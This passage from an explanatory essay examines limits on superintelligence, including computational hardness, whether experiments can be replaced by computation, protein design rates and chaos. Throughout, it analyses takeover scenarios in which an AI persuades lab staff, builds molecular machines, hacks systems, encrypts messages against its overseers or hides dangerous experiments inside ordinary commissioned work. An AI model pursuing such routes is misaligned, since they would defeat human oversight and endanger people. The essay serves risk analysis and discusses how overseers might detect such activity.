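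Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders usually overestimated the figure. He still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments.

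A sudden drop in a model's loss can occur without AI speeding up its own development. The forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed the problem, applied the ideas it had accumulated and used its spare computing power, that would produce such a drop. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing than this one.

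Indices that combine many capability tests leave room for a similar doubt. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist later separated the trends by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If AI systems were making each round of research faster, one would expect repeated speed-ups at the same company. A single doubling at each looks more like two companies adopting the same training method at different times.

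The loss figures also have problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, and the published figures may not correct for this. The test sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more capable.

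That happened because the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The reverse occurs in 2026, when the loss curve bends but two broad capability indices don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

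Even a perfect curve would not give the value of p, because p depends on research effort as well as progress. Suppose progress became seven times faster. If effort, counting staff, computers and AI assistance, also grew sevenfold, each unit of effort would achieve as much as before. If effort grew twentyfold, each unit would achieve about a third as much, but the curve would look the same. AI's contribution to effort is particularly uncertain. Some developers estimate that it makes their researchers two to four times as productive, but people are poor judges of this.

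The kind of work that produces progress also matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, using at most 10¹⁹ operations each, with every combination of published training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The proportions may differ for the largest models. If they don't, an AI would improve its successor more by selecting and writing training text than by inventing a new architecture. AI systems can help with that too, but the task differs from the one in Naam's model, and its difficulty may not grow in the same way.

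The evidence makes an early stall less plausible. Naam's model implies that each gain will be smaller than the last. By late 2026 neither the loss nor the capability indices showed this pattern, though rising investment could be hiding it. The evidence can't rule out a ceiling at a higher level of capability, but a flattening loss curve wouldn't establish one either. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would have some loss, and nobody knows how much ability the last small reductions in loss might bring. Pachocki has said that AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

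### Do hard problems box in every mind?

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, makes a more general argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He objects that people who fear superintelligence reason from a word with no technical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about it or calculate its limits. Computational hardness, by contrast, has an exact meaning, and results about it apply to every possible method, whoever or whatever invents it. His examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability and packing a bag with a weight limit. People meet such problems everywhere, he argues, so an AI will too. He adds that people who want obstacles no AI can get past should build them from hard problems, as cryptographers do.

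Adams admits that nobody has proved P ≠ NP and that he has no exact translation from cryptography to AI safety. His main aim is to raise the standard of argument. He thinks anyone who proposes extreme measures, such as banning whole branches of research, should have a theory at least as rigorous as computational complexity.

He is right that some discussions of superintelligence assume a mind unlimited by computation. If solving a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a trillion times faster than ours can handle only about 40 more variables in the same time. A smarter machine can do better only by using a better method, and for some problems no method is much better.

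But these computational limits apply to people as well. Two chess players face the same game tree, and one of them can still win every game. As Scott Aaronson remarked, machines need only better heuristics than ours. In the same passage, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* reproduces, he wrote that the question of P versus NP "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". He added that a proof that P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

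If brains are physical systems that a computer could in principle imitate, then a limit on all computation can't be lower than what brains already do. Complexity theory could at most set a limit above the best human performance, and nothing in Adams's argument shows how far above. His own examples suggest it could be far above. Conventional programs already find shortest tours through tens of thousands of places, which no person could do, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

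Cryptography is the best example for Adams's argument but an unusual one, because few natural problems are both hard in nearly every instance and useless to solve approximately. He wrote that serious people mostly weren't worried about strong AI making cryptography obsolete. Less than eight months later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer standards remain intact, so this doesn't refute him, but assuming that strong AI can't break cryptography turned out to be riskier than he suggested.

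A sound cipher would not be enough to confine an AI either. Branwen lists methods that leaked documents attribute to the US National Security Agency: intercepting computers in the post to install bugs, stealing keys, tapping private cables between data centres and exploiting errors in software. None of these required solving the underlying mathematical problems. An AI could do the same, or persuade someone to hand over the password. A hard problem is an obstacle only if the rest of the system offers no way around it.

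Hard problems can also work against people trying to confine an AI. The AI could encrypt its messages, and its overseers would then have to solve a hard problem to read them.

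## Could a superintelligence replace experiments with computation?

Experiments take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. Some accounts of how a superintelligence could take over the world assume that it would need very few experiments, because it could calculate in advance what its designs would do. Critics have replied that these calculations are intractable, and for years their favourite example was protein folding. AlphaFold 2 weakened that example by predicting the structures of many proteins accurately. But it learned to do so from half a century of laboratory work, so critics can still cite it as evidence that experiments are needed.

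### Yudkowsky's scenario

The best-known account is in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky calculated that physics would allow a brain a million times faster than ours, which could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and about 19,500 years of thinking in a week. Human hands would seem hopelessly slow to such a mind, so it would look for the shortest route to fast tools of its own, such as molecular machines that build other machines. He imagined it designing proteins, getting commercial laboratories to make them, and using the result as a crude machine for building better ones. He thought this might take about a week from the moment the AI could solve protein folding.

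Yudkowsky later wrote that he was on record by 2008 as expecting superintelligences to solve protein folding. The chapter supports this only loosely. He offered folding as the first step of "one imaginable fast pathway", said he wasn't smart enough to know the best one, and warned that each added detail makes a story less likely to be true. He gave no date or probability to score.

Yudkowsky also had a harder task in mind than the one AlphaFold 2 performs. His AI would "generate DNA strings whose folded peptide sequences fill specific functional roles", which means finding a protein that does a given job. When a commenter raised a similar point years later, he agreed that AlphaFold 2 had not solved the version of the problem that matters for nanotechnology.

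### The exchange of 2012

The critics of 2008 are harder to find. Yudkowsky remembers people asking how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers, but that is his paraphrase. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objected more broadly in his 2008 essay *Thinkism* that without experiments, an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results".

In 2012, a neuroscientist with the username kalla724 argued on the forum LessWrong that an AI "can't get to nanotechnology without a whole lot of experimentation". The argument appears in the comments on Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of Yudkowsky's research organisation, and in *All of kalla724's Comments + Replies*. kalla724 wrote that existing measurements were too incomplete and imprecise, so errors would accumulate as the AI built one inference on another.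 Simulation couldn't fill the gap either, because kalla724 estimated that simulating the creation of a self-replicating machine atom by atom would take decades even for an AI a trillion times faster than all the world's computers combined.

A commenter called dlthomas repeatedly asked how anyone could know that an AI would need experiments. He put the chance that it could manage without them below 10%, but thought a flat "can't" needed a better argument. Another commenter, Bugmaster, replied that the AI only needed an answer with a high enough chance of being right, not a perfect one.

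Nobody had a good estimate of the computation involved. In another thread, a commenter extrapolated from a 2008 project that had designed a simple enzyme, and guessed that designing nanotechnology would take 10²⁵ operations, with a range from 10²¹ to 10⁴⁰. That range is consistent with either side's conclusion, because developers now use around 10²⁵ operations or more to train a single leading AI model, while 10⁴⁰ is far out of reach.

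In the 2012 discussion, one commenter pointed out that models of protein folding are at least NP-hard, so extra computing power should bring diminishing returns. Another replied that proteins do fold, so either nature solves NP-hard problems, or folding isn't one, or nature uses an approximation that works only for some proteins. A biochemist with a doctorate in proteomics favored the approximation, explaining that evolution had kept the rare sequences that fold reliably, while many copies of a random sequence would form "a gummy mess". Cells also destroy many of the copies that still misfold.

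But an AI that designed new proteins would go beyond those that evolution had tested. Yudkowsky answered that if folding scrambled its input as a cipher does, changing one amino acid would produce an unrelated protein, and evolution could never have improved proteins one mutation at a time. This is a good argument that design is feasible close to the proteins evolution has explored, but it doesn't establish how much work is needed. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* objects that evolution had billions of years and an astronomical number of parallel trials, so its success implies little about the computation that anyone else would need.

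A commenter with a background in biology made the best forecast in the 2012 thread, expecting that people would one day predict how proteins fold with approximations and rules of thumb instead of modelling each atom. AlphaFold 2 did roughly that eight years later. kalla724 did worse on another question, arguing that an AI without special social skills would find the internet mostly gibberish and couldn't learn about human behaviour from it. Language models have since learned to converse fluently from much the same material.

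JoshuaZ, a mathematician in the discussion, noticed that specialists in each field seemed to doubt the step in their own field. He took this as evidence that the whole scenario was unlikely. It could equally mean that specialists underestimate what outsiders' methods will achieve in their subject, as several did with Go and protein structure.

### titotal's five steps

The most detailed later criticism comes from titotal, the computational physicist who made the band-gap argument. In 2023 he accepted that an AI could look up all the relevant laws of physics, but not that it could calculate everything it needed from them.

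The AI may also lack facts that it can't calculate. Suppose it finds a note saying that a password is the name of titotal's first cat. A previous owner named the cat, so even a perfect model of titotal's mind wouldn't reveal the name. One commenter replied that a capable AI would look for a flaw in the computer system instead of guessing the password. That is a sensible workaround, but the AI would still be collecting information from the world.

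titotal divided an updated version of Yudkowsky's scenario into five steps, beginning with persuading laboratory staff and ending with coordinated action across the whole planet. He asked whether an AI could get each step right within a few tries and with almost no experiments. Persuasion seemed easy to him. Designing a working molecular machine seemed unlikely, because a protein's shape is easier to predict than its response to electrical signals or other outside forces. He put the chance that at least one step was impossible to compute in practice at above 99%, while stressing that these were guesses.

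He thought a third step was technically impossible to compute without error but that mistakes there would do little harm. If that step and persuasion are certain to succeed, and the other three steps succeed or fail independently, that figure of below 1% requires each of the three to have, on average, less than about a 22% chance of success. Those numbers aren't absurd, but the assumption of independence is doubtful, since an AI that could model one molecular machine accurately would probably be good at modelling others.

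The AI also needn't settle on one plan. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that if one path is blocked, "you choose another". If a hundred independent plans each had a 1% chance of being workable, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was. But real plans share many difficult steps, so a hundred of them are equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

titotal did not conclude that a takeover was impossible. His main claim was that the AI would have to experiment, and that this would change its prospects. Experiments take time, especially when one fails and the AI has to set up a laboratory to find out why. Approximate knowledge leads to mistakes, some of which can't be undone. And each experiment gives people another chance to notice what is going on. He later examined a more exotic part of the scenario, machines with diamond-like structures, in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), after questioning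 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, about the experimental side.

### What AlphaFold 2 replaced

Yudkowsky gave his main reply to this kind of reasoning when answering another writer who had also argued that an AI couldn't develop nanotechnology without help from leading laboratories. Yudkowsky wrote that the same style of thought would have led people in 2008 to conclude that a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve protein folding. He said that structure prediction had seemed to him then to be the hardest step of the route, and that he had claimed only that an AI could solve it for specially chosen proteins with predictable folding. The 2008 passage doesn't mention that restriction, though an AI designing its own proteins could choose easy ones. A program far below superintelligence has since solved the problem for most natural proteins.

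This is a fair warning against confident claims that something can't be computed. titotal answered the same objection by arguing that AlphaFold showed only that the limit for one problem was higher than people had thought, and that a problem in another field may be much harder. That is true, but it also makes a figure like 99% hard to justify for problems that nobody has seriously tried to solve with machine learning.

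AlphaFold 2 is weaker evidence that computation can replace experiments altogether. It spares biologists many new measurements because it was trained on old ones from the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971 and held about 170,000 structures by 2020. *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes the patterns in that archive as especially important to such programs. Nobody has a comparable archive of working molecular machines.

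The archive helps Yudkowsky's case in one respect, because few people in 2008 realised how much a program could learn from it, and other existing data may also contain more than anyone has yet extracted. As a participant in the 2012 thread observed, an AI will at some point be unable to make further progress without physical experiments, but there is no good way to know how far it can get before then.

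The writer whom Yudkowsky was answering also said that a complicated circuit board often works the first time someone builds it because its components are already well understood, and that no such components exist for nanomachines. A commenter suggested simulating the basic parts in great detail once, then designing with simplified models of them, as engineers do with transistors. If that works, most experiments would come early, to check the parts, and later designs would need far fewer.

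### How many designs have to be made?

By 2025 researchers were designing proteins with chosen functions, which provides some direct evidence on whether computation can replace experiments. The most common task is to design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target as an antibody does. In 2024 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported designing small antibodies with a program called RFdiffusion. The group had to screen about 9,000 designs for each of several targets.

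A year later, Chai Discovery tested its model Chai-2 on 52 targets, making at most 20 designs for each. About 16% of the designs bound, and half the targets had at least one binder. Going from design to laboratory result took less than two weeks. Binders that aren't antibodies are easier to design. Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that their program BindCraft, which uses AlphaFold 2's trained network to create new proteins, had success rates from 10% to 100% depending on the target, averaging about 46%.

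If each design succeeds independently with probability s, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s).

This is about 3,000 designs at a success rate of 0.1%, 18 at 16% and 5 at 46%. But the designs aren't independent. If the success rate had been 16% for every target, Chai-2 would have found a binder for 97% of its targets with 20 designs each, but it found one for only half. Some targets were evidently easy and others very hard, so the average success rate is a poor predictor of how a new target will turn out.

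Sticking to a target is also one of the simplest things a protein can do. Enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions, are harder to design. Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute reported in 2025 that it had designed enzymes for a standard test reaction entirely by computer, without the usual rounds of random mutation and screening. The best were comparable in efficiency to natural enzymes. AlphaFold 2 doesn't design functions, as critics had said, but programs built on similar methods can now design at least simple ones.

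Suppose a machine needs ten new proteins and each design has a 46% chance of working. If the AI makes one design for each protein, the chance that all ten work is 0.46¹⁰, or about one in 2,400. If it orders ten designs for each protein and tests them, the chance that every protein has at least one working design is about 98%. That takes 100 designs and one round of experiments. On these numbers, titotal was right that a plan with no tests would almost certainly fail, but a single round of tests is enough to give it good odds.

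The calculation assumes that parts that work separately will also work together, which may be the hardest thing to predict. In one of the LessWrong threads, a commenter described a gene that their laboratory had altered so that cells would read it very fast. The protein's sequence stayed the same, but each section of the chain emerged before the previous one had finished folding, so the sections interfered with each other and the protein didn't work.

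Sometimes the first design succeeds. Moderna and its government partners settled on the sequence for a COVID-19 vaccine within about two days in January 2020, and the vaccine was in use that year. The design included a change that researchers had developed in earlier experiments on related coronaviruses to stabilise the spike protein. The trials took most of a year, but they tested whether the vaccine was safe and effective and didn't change the design.

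### Chaos and control

A superintelligence with unlimited computing power would still face the predictability limit. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, part of a project for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that this limit puts a low ceiling on some abilities, however intelligent the system is. They add that parts of the human brain can behave chaotically, which might make people harder to manipulate precisely.

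*You can't predict a game of pinball*, another post from the project, illustrates this with a ball bouncing between round bumpers. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. An initial error of one atom's width becomes more than two centimetres, nearly the width of the ball. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

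The post also claimed that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan to perform consistently well. A reply used the post's footnote on professional players as a counterexample. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, and avoid the chaotic part of the table. Gwern Branwen claimed that some can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired.

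Frequent correction greatly reduces the precision required. Predicting the ball after 12 bounces requires atomic precision, but a machine that could nudge it back to within a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce would keep the error within five millimetres. The reply gives the real example of fusion reactors, where fast and fairly simple control systems contain plasmas that would otherwise escape in milliseconds.

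*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument would also rule out human planning, yet people manage to plan in a chaotic world. The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* made the argument in its strongest form, inferring from limits on prediction that there is no risk of a runaway AI. For example, it says an AI couldn't outsmart people by using extremely accurate long-term weather forecasts. But people wouldn't have such forecasts either, so this limit doesn't protect them. AI Impacts itself says that chaos rules out takeover plans that depend on long chains of precise predictions, but that for many people such plans are not central to the case for AI risk.

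People's unpredictability is a limited defence against manipulation for a similar reason. A commenter in the 2012 thread distinguished manipulating a particular person from manipulating anyone at all. A fraudster who sends a million emails, for example, doesn't need to predict who will answer.

Unlike pure calculation, control requires continual contact with the system. Controlling the pinball machine requires a camera to follow the ball and some way to push it. An AI that steers events instead of predicting them has to keep observing and intervening, much like an AI that runs experiments, and people may notice. Chaos makes a perfect secret plan worked out in advance much less plausible, but it does little to limit an AI that can act openly or faster than anyone can respond.

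### What this means for AI risk

If experiments remain necessary, a takeover that depends on new physical technology should be slow enough for people to have a chance to stop it. At Chai Discovery's pace of roughly two weeks per round, a plan with 100 rounds, each depending on the results of the last, would take almost four years. Thinking faster would hardly help, because the experiments would take just as long. For the mind Yudkowsky describes, which thinks a million times faster than a human, each round would feel like a wait of about 38,000 years. Making more designs at once can help if it reduces the number of rounds, so the number of rounds matters more than the number of designs the AI needs.

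Delay would also weaken the claim that people must align a superintelligence on the first attempt. The writer who argued with Yudkowsky thought people could study an AI, correct it and build a better version as long as it needed human laboratories and factories to survive and expand. titotal proposed watching for the AI's experiments.

That would work only if the experiments looked suspicious. Companies already let AI systems choose experiments and run robotic laboratories, so a dangerous system might learn much of what it needs from work its owners had asked for. The same writer replied that data about nanomachines would have to come from experiments on nanomachines, not from unrelated projects. This is reasonable while hardly anyone is trying to build such machines, but less so once companies have commercial reasons to try. Plans that rely on hacking, money or persuasion need no new physical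 technology. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 were mathematical, and finding them required no laboratory work.

If few experiments are needed, the warning signs become much weaker. An order for 100 proteins is ordinary for a biotechnology company, so overseers couldn't rely on the number of orders. They would have to check what each design was for before anyone made it, and a project of five rounds would give them about ten weeks. The best early evidence would probably come from open research, where protein engineers could record how many rounds their systems need to make several new parts work together, which binder success rates don't measure.
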